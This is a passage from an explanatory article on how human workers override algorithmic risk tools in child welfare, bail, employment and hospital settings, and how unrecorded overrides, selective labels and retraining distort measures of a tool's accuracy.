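The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with four earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were too low. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the problem lasted until February 2019, and the workers did not know about it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recomputed the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores, which would have given reports with the same displayed score the same chance of an investigation. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose scores were too low and only about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15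 percent of the second. Workers investigated reports that should have had a flag about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

Workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database. They saw the score only after entering the details of the report, and the whole process took 25 to 35 minutes on average, so many had probably formed a view by then.

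But the glitch did not affect reports at random, so it is harder to say what the workers were correcting. A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared reports with the same recomputed score. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for reports whose scores had been understated as for those scored correctly. If workers had only been undoing the glitch, they would have treated the two groups alike. Once investigated, the understated reports also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were probably in more trouble than the corrected scores indicated, and the workers seem to have noticed. Some of what looks like correcting the tool may therefore have been a response to danger that would have been obvious without it.

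The workers took some account of the scores. After the launch, they investigated 77 percent of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. The share of investigations that led to services or a reopened case rose from 25 to 33 percent. Oddly, workers investigated reports that deserved a flag at the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this may be because most of the displayed scores were still fairly high, or because the tool's arrival had made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

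Workers seem to have been worse at catching scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 57 percent of mistakenly flagged reports, compared with 66 percent of all flagged reports, and took this as a sign that workers recognized some false flags. Fogliato and colleagues instead compared the mistakenly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports. Workers investigated the mistakenly flagged ones more often, and fewer of those investigations led to services. This hints at automation bias, perhaps because closing a flagged report meant persuading a supervisor. But this evidence rests on only 41 reports, and the difference in investigation rates was not statistically significant by the study's threshold.

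Like the hotline workers, judges in Maryland were better at catching errors in one direction, although the errors they tended to let through were lenient. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and colleagues of sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly low but to discount ones that were mistakenly high.

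The errors from the Allegheny glitch were also unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was in another system that workers already used. A model that runs correctly on accurate data can still produce a misleading score for a family. Comparing workers' decisions with the recomputed score does not show whether they would notice that kind of mistake, because the recomputed score is only what the tool should have displayed.

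De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that having learned the job before the tool arrived helped workers compensate for the glitch. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this by comparing workers who had screened reports before the launch with workers who started afterwards, and found no evidence that the earlier experience helped. The comparison included only 11 experienced workers and 16 newer full-time ones, so it could have missed a modest difference.

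### Racial gaps with and without the workers

An override can also affect how a tool treats different groups. Fogliato and colleagues estimated what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had decided alone. They selected the reports with the highest displayed scores and kept the number of investigations the same.

| Share of reports investigated | Black children | Other children | Gap |
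|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |

The pattern was similar for poverty. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 65 percent of reports about children in poor neighbourhoods and 54 percent of the others. Workers using the tool investigated 58 and 57 percent, respectively.

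The smaller gap is weak evidence that workers used good judgment and caught another set of errors. If the county had chosen reports by lottery, both gaps would have disappeared, but the county would have missed many children in danger. When one group has higher scores on average, workers who follow the scores loosely will tend to produce a smaller gap than the tool would, whether or not they have good reasons for departing from it.

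The workers don't seem to have been making a special allowance for Black children either. At the same recomputed score, they were more likely to investigate a report about a Black child, both before and after the launch. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes the difference it found between Black and white children to other features of the reports and to the glitch, which overstated the risk to white children more often. We can't tell whether the workers' smaller gap was an improvement without knowing what investigators would have found in the homes that only the tool would have sent them to.

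In Kentucky, judges' overrides widened a racial gap. A bail policy there used an algorithm to sort defendants by risk and recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants at each level. The default was release for low-risk defendants and a bond that required no money for moderate-risk ones. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that Albright (2019) found racial disparities grew in both risk groups. Judges overrode the moderate-risk default more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties were also more willing to follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants than judges in counties with more Black residents.

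If judges treat similar defendants with the same recommendation differently by race, it is hard to believe that all their overrides corrected errors. Albright's finding doesn't identify which overrides were mistaken, though, and a judge may have known something about a particular defendant that the algorithm left out. A lenient default also does little for a defendant whose judge routinely rejects it.

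Differences between judges may help explain why risk tools have rarely reduced incarceration as much as simulations predicted. Fogliato and colleagues cite several studies as evidence of this shortfall, including Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia.

### Swedish caseworkers who did worse than the tool

The clearest evidence that overrides add errors comes from the Swedish Public Employment Service, which uses a machine-learning model with 26 inputs to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. The tool recommends that people with good prospects look for work on their own and that others join a programme such as coaching or vocational training. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, holds a remote meeting with the jobseeker and then decides.

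*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analyses 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Caseworkers departed from the tool in 13.5 percent of cases. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, and the agency spread the slots among caseworkers roughly at random. Caseworkers therefore saw similar mixes of people, so if one caseworker's jobseekers did better than another's, her decisions were the likely cause.

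This still leaves a missing-data problem. If a caseworker sends someone to a programme, nobody can observe whether he would have found a job without it. Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed to study US bail judges. (By Rambjer's account, they found that judges' discretion over an algorithm's recommendations made decisions less accurate on average.)

The method extends a trend among the jobseekers whom the tool would leave to search alone. Suppose that caseworkers who leave 80 percent of them to search alone see 60 percent of that group find work, while caseworkers who leave 90 percent see 58 percent find work. If we continue the line to a caseworker who leaves everybody to search alone, we get 56 percent, which estimates how many would have found work if caseworkers had followed the tool. The estimate depends on the line being straight, or at least on the researcher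 choosing the right curve.

Among people left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the tool's ranking. Only 20 percent of caseworkers beat the tool, although 71 percent did better than a random choice.

Managers also made the tool worse by varying the cutoff for recommending a programme with the length of a person's unemployment, which changed the order in which people qualified for help. The tool as designed would have beaten a random choice by 2.8 points, but the version the agency used beat it by only 1.8. That loss of 1 point was almost as large as the loss from the caseworkers' overrides.

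Caseworkers might have had a good reason to depart from the ranking. The agency wanted both to help the people most at risk of long unemployment and to raise overall employment, and these goals can conflict. Suppose Anna has a 20 percent chance of finding work without training and a 25 percent chance with it, while training would raise Erik's chance from 50 to 70 percent. A tool that prioritizes people with the worst prospects would choose Anna, although Erik would gain four times as much. A caseworker who chose Erik would appear to predict risk poorly but would increase the expected number of people in work.

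If caseworkers were attempting this, it mostly failed. Rambjer compared caseworkers who often departed from the tool with those who rarely did, and estimated that the average amount of deviation lowered full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect after 12 months was smaller and could have been due to chance. Programmes can keep people from looking for work while they attend, so a short follow-up may understate the results of caseworkers who used them more. However, Rambjer found that most of the loss came from which people the caseworkers chose, not from how many they sent. The study would still have missed any benefits of training that took more than a year to appear.

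### Overrides that look wrong but follow the rules

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. Rambjer used these reasons to compare the share of people who found work after caseworkers left them to search alone with the estimated share if every jobseeker had searched alone, which was about 56 percent.

| Caseworker's reason | Jobseekers | Employment compared with the average |
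|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from a transition organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

The caseworkers in the top two rows mostly seem to have been right. They often knew that someone was about to start a job, which the model did not account for. Even when they were only predicting, they picked people who did better than average from a group the tool had flagged as needing help.

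The next two rows probably reflect eligibility rules rather than caseworkers' predictions. The agency's guidelines made people ineligible if they sat on a company's board or already got help from a transition organisation, a body run by employers and unions that assists people who lose their jobs. The tool had no input for either fact. A caseworker who turned these people away was applying the policy, and her override may well have been correct even though many of them stayed unemployed. An evaluation based only on employment would count many of these overrides as errors.

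The last group is more worrying. Caseworkers could insist on a programme and refer people who refused to a unit that could impose sanctions, but in these cases they gave way. The jobseekers may have had good reasons for declining, but few found work. This kind of override is also likely to depend on how firmly someone objects.

These reasons cover a minority of the deviations. By Rambjer's rates, caseworkers departed from the tool about 17,500 times. In roughly 11,000 of those cases, they sent someone to a programme when the tool had recommended searching alone, and they did not have to explain why. The agency also kept no single record of what the caseworker had decided, so Rambjer inferred it, mainly from whether the person started a programme within three months. Some apparent overrides may therefore have been later changes of plan.

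Caseworkers could also update the tool's inputs during the meeting and rerun it, which changed the recommendation in 5 percent of first meetings. The agency would want them to correct a wrong occupation, but they could use the same function for input adjustment. Comparing their decision with the new recommendation would not reveal this.

The Swedish caseworkers, like the hotline workers, narrowed a gap between groups. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives, a bigger difference than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned programmes to 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives. But natives were less likely to be in work when their caseworker deviated more from the tool's recommendations, and immigrants were no better off. The caseworkers did not choose people who benefited from the programmes, at least within a year.

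### Which cases get an override

To improve on a tool, a worker usually needs to know something the tool doesn't take into account. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such knowledge among advisers at Georgia State University. The university had taken part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which software predicted students' academic risk and advisers decided how to help. After four years, the students who got this help had grades 0.16 points higher on average than the control group.

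The researchers paired students who looked nearly identical in the administrative data, such as school grades and test scores at enrolment. They randomly swapped the advisers' actions within the pairs many times. If advisers had relied only on that data and their actions had no effect, the swaps should make no difference to how well the actions predicted students' later results. If the real actions predict the results better than the swapped ones, the advisers knew something about the students that wasn't in the data, or their actions changed the results.

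Of the 20 kinds of action that advisers logged, five passed this test, including recommending a schedule and developing a degree plan. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the actions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. One student had a medical condition and could not walk far between classes, so the adviser found a schedule with classrooms close together. The student got good grades that term.

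The two-thirds figure is better read as an upper limit on the actions this test could detect than as a measure of expertise. Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data cannot establish that an action was expertly chosen. For example, students who ask for a schedule may already have decided to come back next term. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers gave them to students who were in trouble, but the statistics alone can't rule out that the actions did harm. The test also relied on what the university knew at enrolment, so a tool with access to a student's latest grades might have detected some of the same problems.

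The researchers did not have the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so they could not identify overrides directly. Many of the actions probably weren't overrides. A score that marks a student as at risk does not recommend a classroom, so an adviser who finds one is supplementing the tool's output rather than overriding it.

A worker may also see an error and leave it uncorrected. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides over a period, because there are few places in housing and managers are watching. In the model, she should use an override only if the gain is at least as large as the gain she could expect from saving it for later.

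Suppose a frontline worker has one override left and two weeks to go. Each week there is an even chance that the standard decision is already the best one. Otherwise, an override would give somebody either 2 or 10 extra months in stable housing, with equal probability. An override saved for next week would therefore add 3 months on average, half of the 6-month average when there is a mistake to correct. This week she should correct a mistake that would cost someone 10 months but let a 2-month mistake stand, and an evaluator would be wrong to take her inaction as agreement.

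Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, she should override equally often whether the gains are all large or all small. The right frequency depends on how unevenly the gains are spread across cases. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should hold back and wait for one. Waiting has less value when the gains are all similar, so she should then use her overrides more readily.

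The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no automated tool to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to reproduce their usual choices and counted each placement that differed from its prediction as an override. These overrides are therefore departures from the office's own habits, and are at best a rough guide to how people treat a tool.

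Departures from the tree's predictions varied with the supply of housing. The odds that caseworkers would put someone in a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were about 5 percent lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any departure from the tree's predictions were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year begins.

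This fits the idea that workers ration overrides, but one simpler explanation is that a family that has waited through the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday and need an unusual placement. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and they did not measure whether the departures helped anyone. Still, the link with vacancies makes sense, since a caseworker can't move a family into housing that is full. If two families got the same wrong recommendation, the one that arrived when a place was free would be more likely to have it corrected.

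### Why some overrides help and others hurt

The most important difference between these settings is probably whether the worker knew a fact or was making a rival forecast. The hotline workers could look up a family's real history, and some of the Swedish caseworkers knew that a person had a job lined up, so both groups could be fairly sure that the tool had missed something. It is much harder to tell from one meeting that someone will benefit from training. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that people can be expected to see that software has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which children are at risk.

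People may also pursue a goal that the software leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on stores with automated ordering, where managers considered the cost of handling goods, which the system left out. Whether such overrides count as errors depends on whose goal the evaluator measures. An evaluator might judge a manager's overrides by the store's profits, but has no equivalent figure for a caseworker who respects a client's wish not to join a programme.

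Time matters too, because people can only use facts they have time to look up. The hotline workers had about half an hour for each report, but a judge in the very short US pretrial hearings that Esthappan describes has little chance to learn anything that a risk tool has missed. A judge who overrides a recommendation in such a hearing may be relying on a general impression of the defendant, and racial bias can most easily enter through general impressions.

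Workers in at least some of these jobs get little feedback on their overrides. Swedish jobseekers have no personal caseworker, and a local office takes over when someone joins a programme, so the caseworker who overrode the tool may never learn what happened. Rambjer found that the caseworkers who beat the tool were no more experienced than those who didn't. Experience did not seem to help the hotline workers deal with the glitch either. Both findings are what we would expect if people rarely find out which of their overrides were right.

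Incentives may explain why the hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low. If a worker closes a report and the child is later badly hurt, her decision is likely to come under scrutiny. If she orders an unnecessary investigation, the family suffers but the county may never treat it as a mistake. The rule about supervisors also encouraged investigation, since it made closing a flagged report harder than investigating it. None of the studies tested this explanation, and the Maryland judges' tolerance of lenient errors suggests that incentives can work differently elsewhere.

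Overrides of a poor tool are not necessarily good. According to the agency's own figures, the Swedish model classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. Most caseworkers did not do better than the model, even though it seemed to leave them a lot of room to. If a tool performs badly because outcomes are hard to predict, its users will often struggle to predict them too.

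These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the settings differ in many ways and the researchers measured success differently. The hotline studies rely heavily on whether another official later opened a case, whereas Rambjer used payroll records. This difference in measurement could explain some of the contrast between Allegheny County and Sweden.

### What changes as tools improve

Overrides tend to become less valuable as tools improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Suppose a tool gets 200 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and workers correct 40 percent of its errors but wrongly override 5 percent of its correct outputs. They fix 80 cases and spoil 40, so clients benefit overall. If a new version gets only 50 cases wrong and the workers behave as before, they fix 20 cases and spoil about 48, so their overrides now add more errors than they remove.

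If workers notice that the tool has improved, they may override it less and so spoil fewer cases. They may also stop checking it and miss the errors that remain, which might be harder to catch. A tool that could analyse the call would remove some of the hotline workers' advantage, but it would still lack information that nobody had given the county, such as a fact that a parent shares only with a caseworker she trusts.

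The Swedish agency replaced its model in April 2023 and reported that accuracy rose from 68 to 74.9 percent. Caseworkers had needed a committee's approval to move people into job-search assistance against the old model's recommendation. The agency dropped that requirement and let them override the new model in any direction. It also began to show them which factors had mattered most for each prediction. On the arithmetic above, giving caseworkers more freedom just as the model improved looks like a mistake, but the list of factors might help them notice when the model had relied on outdated information, and so choose their overrides better. Rambjer's results all come from the earlier system, so they can't show which effect is larger.

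Average accuracy also doesn't account for the chance that a good tool will suddenly fail. Suppose the improved tool's data feed breaks, and for a month it gets 400 of 1,000 cases wrong. Workers with the same habits would fix 160 cases and spoil 30, a net gain of 130. That would offset more than four normal months, in each of which they spoil 28 more cases than they fix. An office that judged its workers only by the normal months would have good reason to tell them to stop overriding the tool, but then nobody would correct the tool's errors when the feed broke. In Allegheny County, the wrong scores continued for two and a half years after the launch.

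## What an evaluator's figures show when overrides are missing

An evaluator who judges a tool by the final outcomes of its cases is judging the tool and the workers who use it together, just as an audit of signed notes judges both an AI scribe and the clinicians who correct it. How far this misleads the evaluator depends on the tool's error rate (e), the share of its errors that workers fix (d) and the share of its correct outputs that they make wrong (f).

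A case can end wrongly in two ways. Either the tool gets it wrong and nobody fixes it, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases, or the tool gets it right and a worker spoils it, which happens in (1 − e)f. Adding the two gives:

outcome error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

### An office that gets 2.9 percent of cases wrong

A hypothetical office handles 10,000 cases a year with a tool that gets 8 percent of them wrong. Its workers correct 75 percent of the tool's errors and make 1 percent of its correct outputs wrong.

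| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | 800 |
| Workers fix the error | 600 |
| Error remains | 200 |
| Tool is right | 9,200 |
| Workers spoil the right output | 92 |
| Cases that end wrongly | 292 (2.9%) |

If the workers record a tenth of their 692 overrides, and the evaluator treats every other outcome as the tool's own output, her count of the tool's errors will include the 200 errors that workers left uncorrected, the 60 with recorded corrections, and about 83 correct outputs that workers made wrong through unrecorded overrides. She will calculate an error rate of about 3.4 percent for the tool, less than half the true rate.

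The evaluator's estimate assumes that workers record corrective and harmful overrides equally often. It rises to 3.6 percent if they record only corrective ones and falls to 2.2 percent if they record only harmful ones, both far below 8 percent.

If the office then removes the workers because the tool seems reliable, 800 cases will end wrongly instead of 292. If a heavier caseload instead cuts the share of errors that workers fix from 75 to 40 percent, 572 cases will end wrongly. Although the tool hasn't changed, the evaluator's estimate of its error rate will rise from 3.4 to 5.9 percent, and she may well ask the developer what went wrong with it.

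The evaluator will also be slow to notice when the tool changes. If its error rate rises from 8 to 12 percent, it will make 400 more errors, but only 96 more cases will have the wrong outcome. In a smaller office, she could easily mistake an increase of that size for chance.

Very different offices can produce the same outcome figure, so collecting more outcomes won't solve this problem. In each row below, workers change 1 percent of correct outputs to wrong ones, and 292 of 10,000 cases end with the wrong result.

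| Tool error rate | Share of errors workers fix | Wrong outcomes with workers | Wrong outcomes without workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 292 | 200 |
| 4% | 51% | 292 | 400 |
| 8% | 75% | 292 | 800 |
| 16% | 87% | 292 | 1,600 |

To tell these offices apart, the evaluator needs to check the tool's outputs before workers have acted on them, which some audits do.

The last column matters most to a manager considering whether to restrict overrides. Restricting them would help the office in the top row but do serious harm to the one in the bottom row. Overriding reduces wrong outcomes only if workers fix more cases than they spoil, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f, which means e must be greater than f/(d + f). For workers who fix 75 percent of errors and spoil 1 percent of right outputs, the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.76, or about 1.3 percent. If overwork cuts the share of errors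 they fix to 40 percent, the break-even rate rises to about 2.4 percent.

The break-even point depends heavily on how often workers wrongly override correct outputs. Workers who fix 40 percent of the tool's errors but wrongly override 5 percent of its correct outputs add more errors than they fix unless the tool errs in more than about 11 percent of cases. The formula also counts every wrong outcome equally. If the errors that workers fix are five times as harmful as the ones they add, the break-even point for the original office falls to about 0.3 percent. Many people would accept a few unnecessary investigations to protect a child from serious injury, but they could reasonably disagree about how many.

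### Outcomes that nobody observes

So far, the evaluator has known which cases ended wrongly. Often she can't know, as with the reports that hotline workers close without a visit. Similarly, a court learns whether a defendant would have missed his hearing only if a judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). "Labels" are the recorded outcomes that developers use to train and test a model, and they are "selective" here because human decisions determine which cases have one.

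D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Loan officers had made all the decisions in the company's data. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because no loan had been made.

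If the officers had been using the model, that second group would have consisted entirely of overrides. Suppose officers refuse 150 of 1,000 applications that a tool would have approved. The officers were wrong all 150 times if every refused applicant would have repaid, and right all 150 times if every one would have defaulted. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the repayment records don't show where.

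A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives an idea of how many overrides this can affect. The trial tested a tool that scores people on their age and criminal history, then applies a fixed formula to recommend cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports 948 cases in which a judge saw the recommendation. The judge departed from it in 232 of them. In 162 of these, the judge released someone on a signature when the tool had recommended cash bail, so the court could observe what that person did. In the other 70, the judge imposed cash bail when the tool had recommended release, and nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released on a signature.

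A trial like this can show whether the tool helps judges, even though it can't establish how often they are wrong. Suppose there are two randomly chosen groups of 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, judges release 700, of whom 600 behave well and 100 don't. With it, they release 720, of whom 615 behave well and 105 don't. The tool has led to 5 more mistaken releases but has also freed 15 more people who could safely go home, so judges make 10 fewer mistakes overall. We don't know how many of the people still in jail could also have gone home safely. But because the groups are random, the total number of people who would behave well if released should be about the same in each, so it cancels out when we compare them.

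Records from ordinary use, without randomisation, are harder to interpret. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this gets harder still when the decision-maker has information missing from the data. The Allegheny hotline workers, for example, had heard the calls. An evaluator might compare a report they closed with an investigated one that has the same recorded history, but the workers may have closed the first because the caller sounded much less worrying.

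Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this, called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, the evaluator can see how those 90 behaved. She has the model pick the 10 riskiest of them to detain, then compares the behavior of the remaining 80 with that of the 80 of 100 defendants a stricter judge released. This works if the two judges get similar cases. It can't show how the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved.

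That last group is a problem for other corrections too. Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by giving extra weight to similar cases whose outcomes they know. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every case to have had some chance of being in the data. If hotline workers always close a certain kind of report, no similar reports will have known outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a hotline and found that models trained on outcomes did worse when only investigated reports had outcomes. A model trained to imitate the workers' decisions was unaffected, since every report has a decision, but it would also imitate their mistakes.

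Doctors face a version of this problem when they withdraw treatment because they expect no recovery, since nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to such patients. These estimates are imperfect, but leaving the patients out would base the evaluation on an unrepresentative group. Evaluators can also report a range instead of a single figure. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of risks consistent with the observed outcomes and ranks the missing outcomes by how much each would narrow that range relative to its cost.

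### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Workers can also distort a tool's measured accuracy by following its recommendations. For example, a model might flag 100 patients as likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Without extra treatment, 60 of them would. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of those 60 cases, an evaluator who compares alerts with outcomes will find 20 cases of shock and conclude that 80 alerts were false, when only 40 were.

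Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that successful prognostic models could lower their own measured accuracy in this way. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, use septic shock as an example and add that the models with the most effective treatments may look the least accurate. Clinicians could then lose trust in a model that was saving their patients.

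Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on health records. They supposed that clinicians treated some flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that some of these treatments worked. The model's measured accuracy fell, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points caused a distortion of about 40 percent in the measured share of true cases that the model flagged, and about 65 percent in the measured share of alerts that were right.

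They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. In the septic shock example, an evaluator who knew that the alerts had prevented 40 cases would add them to the 20 she observed, for the correct total of 60. In the simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. In a real hospital, the evaluator would need to know who received treatment because of the alerts and how well that treatment works. She would also have to assume that she had accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, an assumption she can't test.

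The correction does not account for silent overrides, such as when a doctor treats sepsis that the model missed. If 30 of the 900 unflagged patients went into shock and doctors saved another 20 on their own initiative, the model will seem to have missed 30 patients when it actually missed 50. Ansari and colleagues leave the figures for unflagged patients as they are because they want to know what would have happened without the model, and doctors would have saved those 20 patients anyway. This is a sensible way to measure what the model adds to ordinary care, but it doesn't show what will happen if a hospital reduces the number of doctors on the ward.

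A hospital can underestimate a model in some respects and overestimate it in others. Doctors make correct alerts look false when they act on them, and they hide the model's misses when they catch cases it failed to flag. Without knowing how often each happens, we can't tell whether the overall accuracy figure is too high or too low.

An evaluator who compares two models can even choose the worse one. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) discusses models that predict which patients will return to hospital, where staff phone some patients after discharge to prevent this. Suppose two models each flag 100 patients. Without calls, 50 of the first model's patients would return, compared with 40 of the second's. But the first model mostly flags people who have misunderstood their medication, so the calls prevent 30 of the 50 returns and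 only 4 of the 40. The evaluator sees 20 returns for the first model and 36 for the second, and keeps the second, even though the first predicted better and flagged more patients whom a call could help.

Chen and colleagues show that the error depends on how closely each model's scores track the effect of the intervention. In a randomised trial, the evaluator can avoid it by using only patients who got no call. They propose reweighting the other patients' data so that she can use it too.

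Another way to evaluate a model is to compare patients just above its cutoff for treatment with patients just below it, who should be very similar apart from the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this approach to models that change during the study. It assumes that clinicians can't systematically alter the model's inputs to influence treatment, but input adjustment breaks this assumption. If the cutoff is a 10 percent risk and a doctor is worried about a patient at 9.8 percent, she might re-enter a borderline reading to get him treated. The group just above the cutoff will then include more patients whom doctors were worried about, and the treatment will look less effective than it is.

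### Retraining on altered records

Developers often retrain a model on recent records, which can carry these distortions into the model. When doctors prevent most septic shock in flagged patients, those patients look fairly safe in the records. A model retrained on those records may stop flagging similar patients, who will then miss the treatment that protected the earlier ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect what they predict, describes this as underestimating the risk for future patients who may not get the intervention.

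The damage may persist through repeated updates. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) finds that scores can swing back and forth when a new score replaces one that was already influencing decisions. Suppose a patient's risk is 60 percent without treatment and 20 percent with it, and doctors treat anyone who scores above 40. A score of 60 leads to treatment, so the next model learns to score similar patients at 20. Doctors then leave such patients untreated, and the model after that learns 60 again. Each model is accurate for the patients it learned from but wrong for the patients it is used on, because the new score changes who gets treated.

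Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues of how deployed models affect their own later performance and that of other models. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in their simulations, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. One model's success could also reduce another's specificity. When the researchers built a mortality model after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury, the mortality model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity.

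One remedy is to leave out the affected cases. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing outcomes that may be confounded could help during retraining. But a developer can only remove the outcomes she can identify, such as those of patients who got treatment after an alert. She has no way to identify a patient whose doctor acted without leaving a record.

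Retraining can also make an overly pessimistic model even more pessimistic. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to ration ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold it from patients with less than a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so he goes without ECMO and dies. After several years of such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0 percent chance for patients like him.

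In that situation, doctors who override the model produce the only evidence that could correct it. If a doctor openly gives ECMO to a transplant patient and he survives, developers can use his case to train the next model. If she instead gets him past the cutoff by leaving the transplant off the form, he also survives, but the records show a lung failure patient without a transplant, so his survival does nothing to help the next transplant patient.

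Adjusted inputs can distort a new model's predictions even if every outcome in the records is accurate. Suppose caseworkers honestly score the needs of 100 foster children at 60, and half of those children have a crisis within a year. Caseworkers raise the scores of another 100 children from 40 to 60 to get their foster parents more money, and 10 of those children have a crisis. A model trained on these records will assign a 30 percent risk to a score of 60. It will underestimate the risk to a child whose score of 60 is honest, so an honest caseworker may have to start inflating scores to get the right result.

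Unrecorded corrections can still improve retraining. In the office that handles 10,000 cases, the final decisions are right 97.1 percent of the time and the tool's outputs only 92 percent, so a developer who trains a new model on the final decisions will be using more accurate answers. Likewise, a company that trains an AI scribe on signed notes could teach it many of the clinicians' corrections without anyone having logged them. This works best when the reason for the correction is somewhere in the data. If a caseworker changed a decision because of something a client told her, the data will contain two apparently identical clients with different results, and the model cannot learn why.

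If workers accept most outputs without checking them, the model will instead learn largely from its own outputs. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that updates can then amplify the model's errors. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested a related process with an image classifier that began with a bias towards labelling images as dogs. Over 90 rounds of retraining, the bias grew faster when the model had labelled 80 percent of the new images than when it had labelled 50 percent. Overall accuracy still improved in both cases because the training set grew tenfold. An evaluator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

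Selective labels are a further problem because a retrained model can learn only from cases that have outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a lender's model accepts only people who repay, so its new data contain no defaults. Training only on accepted cases can leave such a model arbitrarily far from the one the developer would get with everyone's outcomes.

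### Sound tools that nobody uses

Missing information about overrides can also make a good tool look useless. If workers ignore a tool completely and get 10 percent of cases wrong, the final error rate will be 10 percent whether the tool's own error rate is 2 percent or 40 percent. An evaluator who believes that workers follow the tool may then blame it for their mistakes.

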